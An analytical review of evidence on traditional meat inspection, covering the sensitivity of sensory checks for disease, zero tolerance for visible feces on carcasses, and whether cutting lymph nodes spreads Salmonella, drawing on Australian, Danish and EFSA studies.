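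For liver fluke, Hathaway and McKenzie recommended looking at and feeling the liver rather than cutting it, although this was the less sensitive method. A fluke in a liver is unpleasant, but they did not consider it a health risk, and they thought it worth missing 2.5 more cases per 1,000 sheep to avoid cuts that could spread Salmonella. This is sensible, but they had measured only the difference in fluke detection, and they acknowledged that nobody had data on how much risk the cuts posed to consumers.

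Later studies suggest that 90 percent is near the top of the range. Bonde, Toft and colleagues (2010), in *Evaluation of sensitivity and specificity of routine meat inspection*, compared regular inspectors at one Danish slaughterhouse with two veterinary researchers. The two groups independently inspected the organs of 3,054 slaughter pigs.

| Type of disorder | Sensitivity of regular inspectors | Sensitivity of researchers |
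|---|---|---|
| Respiratory | 92% | 81% |
| Heart | 49% | 68% |
| Intestinal | 24% | 91% |
| Parasitic | 16% | 96% |

The inspectors rarely raised false alarms, with specificities of 98 to 100 percent. The researchers found much more disease but also raised many false alarms, flagging about a quarter of the pigs without intestinal disorders.

Bonde and colleagues had no definitive examination to compare against, so they used latent class analysis, a statistical method that estimates the truth from how often observers agree. In the standard version, two groups of observers examine animals from two populations with different amounts of disease. Each population gives three independent numbers: the share of animals that both groups flag, the share that only the first flags, and the share that only the second flags. The resulting six numbers are used to estimate six unknowns: the true disease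 rate in each population and the sensitivity and specificity of each group of observers. This method assumes that the groups make their mistakes independently. If both tend to overlook the same faint lesions, the true sensitivities are lower than the estimates.

Inspectors may see some of the missing disease but not record it, because a minor defect makes no difference to the meat. Denwood, Houe and colleagues found substantial differences in how Danish slaughterhouses recorded some conditions among 461,406 cattle, and attributed them to working practices.

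Training also affects what inspectors record. In *Development and test of a visual-only meat inspection system for heavy pigs*, Ghidini, Zanardi and colleagues (2018) hired six experienced veterinarians to inspect Italian pigs by sight alone. In a preliminary round of about 5,000 carcasses each, they recorded an average of 48 lesions per 100 pigs, with a standard deviation between veterinarians of 19. After more training on how to classify lesions, the standard deviation fell to 5.5. The researchers then compared them with the plant's official veterinarians, who could touch and cut, on the same 38,900 or so pigs. The visual-only group recorded 52 lesions per 100 pigs, against 42 for the official veterinarians. It recorded over six times as many injuries but fewer cases of pneumonia. Inspectors who can touch and cut as well as look can surely detect at least as much as those who only look,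 so much of the gap must come from what each group chose to record and how they classified it.

*A comparative study into procedures for postmortem inspection for finishing pigs* (1992) measured repeatability with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Traditional inspection scored between 0.24 and 0.73, depending on the abnormality, and visual inspection between 0.14 and 0.64. Sensitivity ranged from 0 to 76 percent.

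Inspectors miss more abscesses and arthritis when they only look at carcasses than when they also touch and cut them. *Risk‐based evaluation of postmortem inspection procedures for pigs in Australia* (Hamilton, Gallas and colleagues, 2002) compared traditional and visual inspection on groups of about 30,000 pigs. Traditional inspection missed an estimated 6 percent of abscess cases and 28 percent of arthritis cases, while visual inspection missed 19 and 39 percent. Hamilton and colleagues still expected the two systems to protect consumers about equally, because few of the missed defects carried foodborne hazards compared with normal-looking lymph nodes and carcass surfaces.

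Line speed presumably also limits what inspectors find. The Italian lines ran at 380 to 450 pigs an hour, which is 8 to 9.5 seconds a pig. On a poultry line running at 91 birds a minute, a bird goes by every 0.66 seconds, so each inspector has 1.3 seconds per bird if two share the work and about 2 seconds if three do. Over eight hours, each of the three would examine more than 14,500 chickens. None of the studies above covered chickens, and inspectors could well do worse with them, although a chicken is smaller and so has less to examine. A slower line would help inspectors find visible disease but not Salmonella.

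### Tuberculosis and tapeworm

Inspectors do no better with the diseases that shaped traditional inspection. *Test characteristics of the tuberculin skin test and post-mortem examination* compares examination after slaughter with the skin test, which a veterinarian gives to the live animal, in Northern Ireland, where tuberculosis persists in cattle. It reports that the skin test detected about 89 percent of infected cattle and examination after slaughter about 54 percent. Like the Danish researchers, the team used latent class analysis, with data on 382,789 cattle slaughtered in 2015.

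Other estimates are lower. *The Herd-Level Sensitivity of Abattoir Surveillance for Bovine Tuberculosis*, an Irish study, reviewed the literature and found sensitivities from 9.5 to 55 percent when researchers checked inspectors against detailed laboratory examination. At a small Ethiopian slaughterhouse, routine inspection found tuberculosis-like lesions in 2 of 384 cattle, while a more thorough inspection found them in 18, according to *Evaluation of Postmortem Inspection Procedures to Diagnose Bovine Tuberculosis*. This puts the sensitivity of routine inspection at 11 percent, which is probably an overestimate because both inspections would miss infected cattle without visible lesions. *Comparative Evaluation of ELISA Tests for Bovine Tuberculosis Detection* (2026) identifies the lack of visible lesions in many infected animals as the main reason slaughterhouse surveillance misses so many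 cases.

The figure usually given for the share of cattle infected with beef tapeworm that inspectors detect is an assumption. *Risk-based inspection as a cost-effective strategy to reduce human exposure to cysticerci* modeled 2.5 million slaughtered cattle and assumed that inspectors detect 15 percent of infected animals, within a range of 4 to 25 percent. It put the share of cattle infected at 0.086 percent, or 2,150 animals. At 15 percent detection, inspectors would find about 320 of them and pass the other 1,830.

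These figures go further than the critics' second step. Sensory inspection can't detect the bacteria at all, and it is a weak test for several diseases that it can detect. The figures are therefore hard to use as evidence that inspectors protect the public well. Critics also can't treat visible disease as a solved problem, because it appears rare partly because inspectors miss cases.

### Whether the visible defects are dangerous

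The third step in the argument is that most of what inspectors find is harmless. The fullest evidence comes from an Australian review by Pointon and colleagues, which began in 2016 and covered cattle, sheep, goats and pigs. They compared the abnormalities inspectors find with the hazards that cause foodborne illness in Australia, and concluded that most of the abnormalities affect wholesomeness, not safety. They identified Salmonella Typhimurium as the most likely hazard in fresh meat, but Salmonella caused or contaminated only a minority of the visible abnormalities.

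Pleurisy, an inflammation of the lining of the chest, is a leading reason for condemning parts of pigs in Australia, and it isn't associated with any foodborne hazard. Melanoma is another example. A survey of about 130,000 pigs found it on the skin of 1,989. It had reached the nearest lymph nodes in fewer than 3 percent of those pigs and had not spread further in any of them.

The researchers also tested cattle and pigs that inspectors had condemned entirely because of multiple abnormalities. Most of these animals had recovered from an earlier infection that left scars and abscesses. The bacteria that had caused the illness were mostly still in the original lesions but not in the meat, and the laboratory recovered no Salmonella from any site it tested. Trimming could have made most of these carcasses wholesome.

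The meat industry initiated the review, and its authors include people at a beef processor and at industry bodies. The industry asked them, among other things, to find tasks that companies could take over from inspectors. This is a reason for caution, although the researchers published their methods and the regulators reviewed the findings before changing the national standard. Pointon and Hamilton also worked on both earlier Australian pig studies, which Hathaway co-authored, so the Australian and New Zealand evidence comes from a fairly small group of people. A similar study by someone with no connection to the industry or to the regulators who wanted the change would be useful.

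The conclusion also holds only where livestock are healthy. Australia declared itself free of bovine tuberculosis in 1997. García-Díez, Saraiva and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of the Slaughterhouse in Surveilling Animal and Public Health*, collected studies of why inspectors condemn cattle. In one Ethiopian study, tuberculosis accounted for 85 percent of the condemned carcasses. In two American studies, malignant lymphoma, a cancer, accounted for 40 and 22 percent. Because people can catch tuberculosis from cattle, cutting inspection could be dangerous in Ethiopia even if it is justified in Australia.

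### What inspection still catches

Counting defects also gives a bruise the same weight as blood poisoning. In *Federal inspection of cattle*, VanHook (2021), a veterinarian at FSIS, sets out the conditions that American inspectors still look for, several of which matter to health.

Septicemia, or blood poisoning, is probably the most important of these in everyday work. FSIS condemns every carcass that shows signs of it, and every cow or sheep that arrives with a temperature above 105°F (40.5°C). In a guide to pneumonia in cattle, Pointon and colleagues judged that foodborne bacteria may be in the meat of an animal in the early, feverish stage of infection but are unlikely to be in the meat of one with old scars. An inspector who can tell the two apart protects consumers and avoids throwing away good meat. Condemnation rates varied unexpectedly between Australian slaughterhouses with comparable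 cattle, which shows that the plants did not make this distinction consistently.

American inspectors still cut 13 lymph nodes in every cattle carcass to look for tuberculosis. If the disease has spread, FSIS condemns the animal. If it is confined to one place, the plant removes that tissue and cooks the rest at 170°F (77°C) for at least 30 minutes. FSIS also condemns a carcass that is heavily infested with tapeworm cysts, but the plant can sell a lightly infested one after freezing it for long enough.

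Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, is different because people can catch the human form from beef products, and ordinary cooking doesn't destroy the protein that causes it. Inspectors look for signs of it in the pens before slaughter. FSIS condemns all cattle that show signs of a nervous disorder or cannot stand or walk without help, and it tests those with nervous disorders for BSE. Infected cattle look healthy for years, so inspectors can catch only late cases. BSE is still an exception to the claim that the senses are useless against serious modern hazards. It supports keeping inspectors in the pens but has little bearing on whether they should examine carcasses.

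Slaughterhouse inspection also helps countries detect livestock diseases. García-Díez and colleagues credit traditional inspection with the early detection of a foot-and-mouth outbreak in pigs at an English slaughterhouse, and with catching outbreaks after other surveillance had failed. Foot-and-mouth disease poses little danger to people but can devastate farming. García-Díez and colleagues use the case to defend touching and cutting, but the disease causes lameness and blisters on the feet and snout, so the outbreak better supports looking at the animals. Infections of the heart valves and a form of pneumonia in pigs are better evidence for touching and cutting, because visual-only inspectors have missed them.

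Inspection that misses most infected animals does not protect the people who eat those animals, but it can still help officials find infected herds. Suppose inspectors detect only 30 percent of cattle with tuberculosis, and a farm sends five infected animals to slaughter. If each miss is independent of the others, the chance that inspectors miss all five is 0.7 to the fifth power, or 17 percent. They therefore have an 83 percent chance of finding at least one infected animal, and one is enough for officials to trace the farm and test the rest of the herd.

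### Whether these diseases are rare because inspection worked

If inspection made tuberculosis and tapeworm rare, their rarity is a poor reason to stop inspecting. Ghidini and colleagues credited more than a century of inspection with protecting consumers from bovine tuberculosis and parasites, although they thought traditional inspection was unsuited to today's main hazards. They also wrote that industrialized countries now control the older diseases more effectively through eradication plans. Pointon and colleagues attributed Australia's position largely to better animal health and the elimination of diseases that people catch from meat.

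Inspection probably played only a secondary part in controlling tuberculosis. By the time an animal is inspected, it may have been infecting others for years, and inspection misses about half of cases or more. Skin tests of live herds detect more infected cattle, and sooner. Inspection has helped by leading officials to infected herds and keeping the worst carcasses from consumers, but the United Kingdom has inspected meat for generations and still has the disease. Hansen (2018) reports 0 to 29 cases a year in British pigs from 2000 to 2010. Denmark has been officially free of bovine tuberculosis since 1980, but its last cases, in farmed deer in 1994, came from imported animals, so a country that has eliminated the disease still needs a way to detect its return.

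The beef tapeworm cycles between people and cattle, which swallow its eggs from human waste. Inspection interrupts this cycle by removing cysts from meat, but at a sensitivity of 15 percent it would catch only about one infected animal in seven. Sewage treatment, freezing and cooking probably account for more of the decline in tapeworm infections. Inspectors may be better at finding heavy infestations, which are easier to see and presumably infect more people. If so, the share of infected cattle they catch understates how much they reduce human infection.

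Low sensitivity also limits what an absence of findings can prove. An Australian survey found no confirmed tapeworm cysts in 493,316 cattle in 2008. If inspectors had caught every case, this would mean with 95 percent confidence that fewer than about 6 cattle per million were infected. If they caught only 15 percent, the limit rises to about 40 per million, which is still very rare. The result therefore supports reducing routine cutting in Australia even if inspectors missed most cases.

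In July 2023, Australian regulators ended the routine cutting of cattle cheeks during inspection. Inspectors must still examine the whole carcass, including the cheeks, if the animal has grazed where it could have picked up tapeworm eggs. They rely on declarations from farms to identify these animals. This is a reasonable way to focus inspection if the declarations are accurate. In Europe, García-Díez and colleagues found that the equivalent forms for pigs and poultry contained too little information on animal health and food safety to fully support visual-only inspection.

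## Whether visible contamination reveals invisible bacteria

Inspectors cannot see Salmonella, but defenders of traditional inspection can argue that they may not need to. The bacteria mostly reach meat in feces, in the contents of a torn gut, or from a dirty hide that touches the flesh during skinning, and an inspector can see all of these.

Visibly soiled carcasses often carry more bacteria than clean-looking ones, particularly if they are soiled with feces. But clean-looking carcasses are far more common, and they also carry a lot of bacteria.

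### What an indicator has to do

An indicator is something easy to observe that people take as a sign of a hazard that is hard to observe. Inspectors use visible feces as an indicator, and laboratories use generic E. coli, a mostly harmless gut bacterium.

An indicator can sort safe carcasses from dangerous ones only if the hazard is common when the indicator is present and rare when it is absent. Suppose every chicken carries Campylobacter, whether soiled or clean. Every bird an inspector removes for being soiled is then contaminated, but so is every bird that passes, so the inspection protects almost nobody. Now suppose one soiled bird in 50 carries it and no clean bird does. The inspector then discards 49 harmless birds for every contaminated one, but the birds that pass are free of Campylobacter.

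People who defend visual checks can mean that soiled carcasses carry more bacteria than clean ones, that clean-looking carcasses are safe, or that plants with more soiled carcasses have more pathogens. The last claim could be true even if an inspector could learn nothing about the bacteria on a single carcass by looking at it.

### Zero tolerance for visible feces

In February 1993, FSIS began enforcing a rule based on this indicator, "zero tolerance" for visible contamination on carcasses (Neff, 1994, *Another bout with zero tolerance*). A quality official at the National Cattlemen's Association told Neff that everybody wanted fewer pathogens, "but we just disagree on how to do it."

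In February 1997, FSIS added the policy to its poultry regulations, so that birds with feces on them may not enter the chilling tank. That November it published *Livestock Carcasses and Poultry Carcasses Contaminated With Visible Fecal Material* (1997), a notice on how the policy fits with HACCP. According to FSIS training material (2021), the notice established that the agency views the rule as a food safety standard, so companies cannot treat feces on a carcass as a cosmetic defect. For cattle, sheep and pigs, the rule also covers milk and ingesta (food from the animal's stomach). FSIS inspectors check these carcasses at or just after the final rail, near the end of the slaughter line.

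The rule covers visible feces and sets no limit on bacteria. FSIS (2020) justifies it by calling feces, ingesta and milk "primary avenues for the spread of pathogens". That is a good reason to keep them off meat, but a carcass without visible feces may still be contaminated. A gram of chicken feces contains roughly 275 million E. coli, according to earlier research cited in *Small Contaminations on Broiler Carcasses Are More a Quality Matter* (Libera, Lipman and Berends, 2023). At that concentration, a speck weighing a tenth of a milligram would hold about 27,000 E. coli. It would be about half a millimeter across, and an inspector with two seconds per bird could easily miss it.

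### Cattle, sheep and pigs

In 1993, Jericho, Bradley and colleagues published a method for scoring visible dirt on carcasses alongside bacterial counts. Colin Gill, a meat scientist at Canada's agriculture department, reviewed this and later work in *Filth on Animals and Carcasses and the Microbiological Condition of Meat* (2003). He reported that dirt scores for particular sites on beef carcasses were only weakly correlated with the bacteria there. In another study, of beef carcasses that plants had held back because of visible contamination, most of the dirty spots carried no more bacteria than is normal for beef.

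The sheep studies had mixed results. Spots with feces or wool on them carried substantially more bacteria than the same spots on the same carcasses when they looked clean. But when researchers compared two ways of dressing sheep (skinning and gutting them), the method that produced cleaner-looking carcasses left more bacteria on them.

Gill thought the findings conflicted partly because researchers had measured different things. Some swabbed visible dirt, while others swabbed fixed sites whether or not they looked dirty. Some judged single spots, while others judged whole carcasses or groups of carcasses. A swab from a smear of feces will probably pick up a lot of bacteria, but a swab from the brisket may not if the smear is on the leg.

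Dirt on the live animal is an even weaker guide to bacteria. *Visual evaluation of cattle cleanliness and correlation to carcass microbial contamination* (2011) covers 15 cattle from each of five cleanliness classes, from very clean to very dirty. The dirtier cattle had higher bacterial counts on both hide and carcass, and carcasses from the three dirtiest classes were more likely to exceed European limits. *Visual cleanliness scores of cattle at slaughter and microbial loads* covers 100 cattle at two slaughterhouses, scored from 1 to 4. Only the very dirty cattle differed from the rest in microbial load, and cleanliness had no clear relationship with E. coli O157. The two studies are compatible if only heavy dirt makes much difference.

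How workers skin the animal probably matters more than how dirty its hide is. *Microbiological Quality of Australian Beef, Sheep and Pork Carcases, Cuts and Offals* compares six beef plants whose average counts ranged from about 2.5 to 45 bacteria per square centimeter. The two plants with the highest counts slaughtered long-haired cattle, which collect mud and feces in wet weather. Another plant in the same region slaughtered similar cattle at a similar speed but had much lower counts.

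Companies can also make animals look cleaner without making the meat safer. *Effects of postexsanguination dehairing on the microbial load and visual cleanliness* (Schnell, Sofos and colleagues, 1995) compared 10 cattle dehaired before skinning with 10 that were not. According to Gill, dehairing left less visible filth on the carcasses but did not reduce the bacteria. Washing sheep before slaughter also made carcasses look cleaner, but if the fleece was still wet at skinning, the meat carried more bacteria than meat from unwashed sheep.

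Slaughter plants usually leave the skin on pigs, and they scald and singe it, which kills most of the bacteria. Fürstenberg, Langkabel and colleagues (2023), in *Agar Contact Method as a Valuable Tool to Identify Slaughter Hygiene Deficiencies*, sampled the skin of 87 pigs at seven stages, from the pens to just before chilling. The average count fell from about 3 million bacteria per square centimeter after stunning to about 200 at the end. The five pigs that arrived with the most bacteria ended up with about the same counts as the five that arrived with the fewest. The study measured bacteria, not dirt, but a pig's condition on arrival is evidently a poor guide to how many bacteria its carcass will carry.

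Gill did, however, cite a strong correlation between how often gut contents visibly soiled pig carcasses and how many bacteria the carcasses carried. This may be because the gut is opened after scalding and singeing, which leave few bacteria on the skin, so a spill adds a large share of the total.

### Chickens

Brito, Machado and colleagues (2025) made the most direct comparison in *Microbiological Quality and Presence of Salmonella spp. in Broiler Carcasses*. Over six weeks at one slaughterhouse, they took 30 chickens with gut contents visible on the outside and 30 without, right after a machine removed the organs. They rinsed each bird in a bag and tested the liquid. The table shows their results alongside those of a study by Giombelli and Gloria, as summarized by Libera and colleagues.

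| | Visibly soiled | Visibly clean |
|---|---|---|
| Typical E. coli per gram (Brito) | 50,000 | 5,500 |
| Birds with Salmonella (Brito) | 10 of 30 | 13 of 30 |
| Birds with Campylobacter jejuni (Giombelli and Gloria) | 58.8% | 17.6% |
| Birds with Campylobacter coli (Giombelli and Gloria) | 11.6% | 9.8% |

Soiled birds in the first study carried about nine times as many E. coli as clean ones, but counts varied widely within each group. If one bird were picked at random from each, the clean bird would carry more E. coli about one time in seven. Salmonella was slightly more common on the clean birds. With only 30 birds in each group, that difference could easily be chance, and the true rate on soiled birds could still be about 14 percentage points higher than on clean ones. But 13 of the 30 clean-looking birds carried Salmonella, which is too many to consider such birds safe, even allowing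 for sampling error.

Visible soiling did predict Campylobacter jejuni, which was more than three times as common on soiled birds. Yet even here, removing the soiled birds would achieve little. Libera and colleagues cited a study in which 2 to 5 percent of birds had feces on them just before chilling. Take 10,000 birds and the top of that range:

- 500 birds are soiled, and 294 of them carry the bacterium.
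- 9,500 birds look clean, and 1,672 of them carry it.

Removing every soiled bird would remove 294 of 1,966 carriers, or 15 percent. The other 85 percent would go to the shops looking clean.

E. coli counts vary enormously among clean-looking birds. In a European study by Cibin and colleagues, counts on visibly clean birds after gutting ranged from about 20 per gram to about 24 million per gram. The highest count on soiled birds was about 11 million per gram. In Argentine plants, Jiménez and colleagues found no significant difference in E. coli between soiled and clean birds.

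Small spots of visible contamination may matter less than big smears. The Dutch poultry processors' association asked Libera and colleagues at Utrecht University whether a small visible spot makes a chicken unfit to eat. They simulated 50,000 birds, taking most of the bacterial counts for the skin and the spots from published studies. They did not know the typical weight of a small spot, so they assumed a range. They concluded that such spots are a matter of quality, not safety, and that zero tolerance for them does not protect consumers.

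This is convincing for food from the crop, the pouch in a bird's throat. In the model, a spot of up to 0.2 grams added less than 2 percent to the typical count of any type of bacteria. It is less convincing for feces. The paper reports that a fecal spot of 1 to 10 milligrams contributes 3.9 percent of the E. coli on the bird, but that is a percentage of the logarithm of the count. When the results are converted to actual counts, the spot raises the typical E. coli count by about 80 percent and the typical Campylobacter count by about 17 percent. The model also assumes that a gram of feces contains more E. coli than total bacteria, which is impossible, so its finding that feces add nothing to the total count is worthless.

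Even so, an 80 percent increase is small compared with the ordinary variation between birds. In the same model, a bird one standard deviation above the average carries about four times as many E. coli as an average bird. Zero tolerance for small fecal spots probably removes some bacteria, but not many.

Removing visible dirt does little to reduce the bacteria on carcasses. Giombelli and Gloria found the same bacterial counts on soiled birds before and after trimming, and a water spray removed only about 20 percent of the bacteria. Gill accepted that trimming or vacuuming a spot on beef reduces the bacteria there, but the spots are small and the untouched areas may carry just as many, so he judged the effect on the plant's output too small to detect.

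### What a shared bath does

Soiled and clean birds pass through the same machines, and in many plants they then sit together in a tank of cold water. The FAO, the United Nations food and agriculture agency, warns that these tanks can wash Salmonella off contaminated birds and onto uncontaminated ones.

*Contamination of Carcasses with Salmonella during Poultry Slaughter* (2008), which covers 56 flocks of broilers, suggests that visible contamination can be a poor guide to Salmonella. Only 7 flocks had Salmonella in their guts, but the carcasses of 31 were contaminated after slaughter, so at least 24 flocks must have picked it up elsewhere, probably from other flocks or the equipment. If the guts of birds in those 24 flocks tore, the spilled contents would have been visible but free of Salmonella, while carcasses that looked clean could have picked it up from a machine.

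When bacteria spread between birds, the difference between soiled and clean ones is harder to detect with a test for the presence of Salmonella than with a bacterial count. A soiled bird that sheds half its bacteria may still have a much higher count than its neighbor, but a few Salmonella cells are enough to make the neighbor test positive.

A chilling bath can also remove the difference between soiled and clean birds by cleaning both. In *Effect of Prechill Fecal Contamination on Numbers of Bacteria Recovered*, Cason and colleagues cut 18 chickens in half, spread a tenth of a gram of feces on the breast of one half, waited ten minutes and sprayed both halves until the feces were no longer visible. After chilling, the bacterial counts on the two halves did not differ, according to Libera and colleagues. Cibin and colleagues also found that chilling made the differences between soiled and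 clean birds insignificant. WATTAgNet's *Survey shows processing reduces chicken bacteria* reported a 2007–08 USDA survey in which the share of birds with Salmonella fell from 41 percent before gutting to 5 percent after chilling, in plants that also used antimicrobial treatments.

A finding of no difference between soiled and clean birds after the chiller is hard to interpret. The soil may not have mattered, or the tank may have spread the bacteria evenly or killed most of them. Consumers benefit if the tank killed the bacteria, but not if it spread them. The risk of spread supports FSIS's decision to apply the poultry rule before birds enter the tank, where a dirty bird can contaminate others.

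### Judging the line instead of the bird

Because birds pass through shared equipment, visible soiling can also be a poor guide to which birds carry bacteria but a good guide to how common bacteria are across the line. Suppose a gutting machine is well adjusted on Monday, when 2 percent of birds come out soiled and 20 percent carry Salmonella. On Tuesday it is badly adjusted and tears more guts, and the spilled contents spread from the machine to the birds that follow. Now 8 percent come out soiled and 40 percent carry Salmonella. On each day, soiled and clean birds carry Salmonella at the same rate.

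An inspector who counted soiled birds would know that something was wrong on Tuesday, even though a researcher who compared soiled with clean birds on either day would conclude that soiling was unrelated to bacteria. In a sample of 200, the inspector would expect about 4 soiled birds on Monday and 16 on Tuesday. Treating 10 or more as a warning would catch about 95 percent of days like Tuesday and give a false alarm on fewer than 1 percent of days like Monday. The inspector would have the result within minutes, whereas the Salmonella test that Brito and colleagues used takes almost three days of incubation before anyone can look for colonies. The warning is only useful if somebody adjusts the machine or an inspector stops the line.

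Even critics of the zero-tolerance rule see some value in monitoring or reducing visible contamination. Libera and colleagues wanted producers to keep checking for small spots because the spots can show that a machine needs adjusting. Gill, who thought zero tolerance wasted effort, wrote that within a given dressing process, practices that reduce spillage or the transfer of filth usually also reduce bacteria, including bacteria that come without visible filth.

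Comparing one plant with another is harder, because plants differ in their animals, equipment, washes and chillers. Sheep carcasses dressed by the cleaner-looking method had more bacteria, and the Australian beef plants with similar cattle had very different counts. In the largest American data set, FSIS (2008) matched inspection records from 154 chicken plants with the Salmonella rates on their birds. Its model predicted that cutting violations of sanitation requirements by 75 percent would prevent an average of 2,321 illnesses, with a 30 percent chance that illnesses would not fall at all. The violations included many things besides feces on birds, so this is weak evidence about soiling. Settling the question would require counting soiled carcasses and testing for pathogens at many plants, before and after the chiller, over the same months.

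## Whether touching and cutting carcasses spreads bacteria

Inspectors' hands and knives touch one carcass after another, as plucking machines and chilling tanks do. Some critics of traditional inspection argue that touching and cutting fail to find dangerous bacteria and, because of this repeated contact, can also move bacteria onto clean meat. They say this can leave consumers worse off than if the inspector had only looked.

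There is reasonable evidence from pig slaughter that hands-on inspection spreads bacteria. Nobody has measured whether it causes more illness than it prevents.

### From a lymph node to the next carcass

Lymph nodes filter out bacteria, so a healthy pig that has swallowed Salmonella can carry it in the nodes of its throat and gut. The bacteria mostly stay inside a node while it is intact. Many healthy pigs also carry Yersinia enterocolitica, a cause of diarrhea, in their tonsils.

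Traditional pig inspection required a cut into the lymph nodes under every pig's jaw, chiefly to look for tuberculosis. If a node is infected, the blade picks up bacteria. The inspector then uses the same blade and hands on the next node, organ or pig, and spreads some of the bacteria to clean meat. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) gives the European Union scientific advice on food. Its *Scientific Opinion on the public health hazards to be covered by inspection* (2011) called repeated cutting of this kind "a perfect way of spreading pathogens". It also criticized presenting the head, organs and carcass together, because this brings the heavily contaminated head close to the rest of the meat.

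On a fast line, an inspector has less than 10 seconds for each pig, so it is hard to imagine them thoroughly cleaning their hands and knife after every animal.

In two large Australian pig plants, 14 percent of inspectors' hands carried Salmonella during routine work, according to Pointon and colleagues. Half of the samples contained E. coli, with a typical count of about 170 per swab. This shows that inspectors pick up bacteria, but not how many they pass on. In Portuguese slaughterhouses, 9.3 percent of meat handlers also tested positive for Salmonella.

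*Microbiological Quality of Pig Carcasses in a Slaughterhouse under Risk-Based Inspection System* (Cavalheiro, Gené and colleagues, 2022) cites a Belgian study that measured higher levels of Salmonella and of bacteria that indicate poor hygiene on carcasses where inspectors cut into heads and tonsils. Other differences between plants could explain this association. The paper also cites a Brazilian computer model in which traditional inspection raised the share of contaminated carcasses from 1.2 to 95.7 percent. The surveys it lists of traditionally inspected pigs in Brazil, Europe and China found Salmonella on far fewer carcasses, between 1 and 24 percent. If the model is right, most of the contamination must be washed off before sampling or be too slight for a swab to pick up.

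Pointon and colleagues reported a similar pattern in studies of real carcasses. Inspection generally raises bacterial counts only slightly, but it may substantially raise the share of carcasses that carry some bacteria. A knife that spreads a few cells over many carcasses would have this effect. The risk to consumers depends on whether the cells later multiply and whether cooking kills them.

### How much of the contamination comes from inspection

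The inspector is one of many sources of bacteria. Fürstenberg and colleagues estimate that over 70 percent of the Salmonella on a carcass comes from the pig itself, and less than 30 percent from other pigs, machines, surfaces and everyone's hands. These figures do not isolate the effect of inspection, because a knife can also carry Salmonella from a pig's lymph node to the same pig's meat.

Many pigs are infected with Salmonella before an inspector touches them. *Rethinking the fight against pig-related human salmonellosis in the European union* cites a survey in which about 10 percent of pigs at slaughter in the EU were infected, and up to a third in some countries. More can catch Salmonella in the holding pens, which plants cannot properly disinfect during the working day. *Identification of the Source for Salmonella Contamination of Carcasses* cites a study that found Salmonella in 14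 percent of swabs from pigs' mouths just after bleeding.

Scalding and singeing kill bacteria on a pig's skin, but according to EFSA, the machines that remove the hair and polish the skin put some back, and gutting adds more. EFSA cited evidence that any single improvement has a limited effect on Salmonella and that plants reduce it most by making several at once. Ending routine cutting during inspection would probably help only modestly by itself.

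The harm from cutting also depends on the species. Meat & Livestock Australia, an industry body, reported a survey of 1,464 lymph nodes from cattle at five slaughterhouses. Only seven, or 0.48 percent, contained Salmonella. This doesn't settle the question for cattle, because the survey covered nodes in places such as the shoulder and hind leg, while inspectors also cut nodes in the head and beside the lungs. But if those nodes are contaminated as rarely, a knife that cuts them will rarely pick up Salmonella.

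### Setting the benefit against the harm

The *net effect* of an inspection technique is the harm it prevents by removing hazards, minus the harm it causes by spreading them. It is negative when the bacteria spread by inspection outweigh the infected tissue that inspectors remove. In symbols:

Net effect = (R × a) − (S × b)

R is the number of infected abnormalities that inspectors find and remove, and a is the average number of illnesses each would have caused. S is the number of carcasses they contaminate in the process, and b is the average number of illnesses each contaminated carcass causes.

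Pointon and colleagues used earlier Australian data to model the cutting of lymph nodes in pigs' heads. In their 2024 review, they reported that inspectors potentially contaminated 214 other carcasses for each Salmonella-infected abscess they found.

The ratio is less surprising given that the Australian study from 2000 commonly found 100 normal-looking contaminated nodes for each abnormal one. An inspector has to cut all of them to find the few with abscesses. If each contaminated normal-looking node spread bacteria to two more carcasses, about 200 carcasses would be contaminated for each abnormal-looking infected node.

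The model did not estimate how much illness an infected abscess left in place or a newly contaminated carcass would cause. With a ratio of 214 to 1, cutting does net harm unless the abscess would cause more than 214 times as much illness as the carcass. If one person falls ill for every 100 infected abscesses left in, cutting is worthwhile only if fewer than one person falls ill for every 21,400 carcasses that inspectors contaminate. An abscess can contain far more bacteria than a knife leaves behind, so a factor of 214 is possible. The 214 carcasses are also only potentially contaminated, and some would have carried Salmonella anyway.

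The figure makes net harm plausible for this one cut but doesn't prove it. It also provides little evidence about techniques that open no lymph nodes, such as feeling a liver.

Since 2007, the Australian standard has let plants look at the head nodes without cutting them, or remove or discard them. Removing a node whole gets rid of any infection without opening the node, but inspectors then can't check inside it for signs of tuberculosis.

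Pointon and colleagues weighed the spread of bacteria against the abnormalities that inspectors miss when they only look. Across their comparisons, visual inspection commonly led to extra misses in between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 carcasses, an increase they called negligible. In the earlier trial by Hamilton and colleagues, the share of abscess cases missed was 13 percentage points higher with visual inspection, but that figure applies only to pigs with abscesses. If 1 pig in 100 has one, the difference is 1.3 extra misses per 1,000 carcasses, close to the top of the range Pointon and colleagues reported.

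Australia slaughters about 5.6 million pigs a year, so the range for any one abnormality works out to 560 to 5,600 more missed cases a year. These matter little if nearly all of them are old scars, as the Australian evidence suggests, but would matter more where serious disease is common.

The meat industry, which initiated the review, stood to gain from the result. Meat & Livestock Australia estimated the benefit to the industry at 102 million dollars in net present value, partly because plants would waste less meat. It also published the main technical report, by Pointon, Hamilton and Kiermeier (2018), in *Review of the Post-mortem Inspection and Disposition Schedules of the Australian Standard*, with matching funds from the Australian government. The hand-swab results could still be right, but an independent model that counted illnesses would be stronger evidence.

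### The European opinion and the rule of 2014

In 2000, a scientific committee advised the European Commission to stop the routine cutting and feeling of pigs raised for meat. In May 2010, the Commission asked the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) for a series of opinions on meat inspection, starting with pigs. The pig opinion ranked Salmonella as the most relevant hazard in pork, followed by Yersinia and the parasites Toxoplasma and Trichinella.

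EFSA then rated how well the existing inspection protected people from each hazard in pork. It found a clear benefit only for Trichinella, which inspectors find by testing meat in a laboratory. It rated the benefit as "some" for the pork tapeworm and questionable for the family of bacteria that includes tuberculosis. It found no benefit for Salmonella, Yersinia, Toxoplasma or Campylobacter. The health case for touching and cutting every pig therefore rested mainly on tapeworm and tuberculosis, both of which EFSA considered rare in pigs.

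EFSA's panel on biological hazards concluded that inspectors should stop touching and cutting pigs in routine slaughter, because the risk of spreading bacteria was higher than the risk of missing the conditions those techniques were meant to find. The panel's assessment was qualitative and relied on expert judgment, because much of the data needed to rank the hazards was missing. It cited the Australian studies from 2000 and 2002 in support, and the later Australian review cited EFSA in turn, so the agreement between Europe and Australia is weaker evidence than two independent investigations would be.

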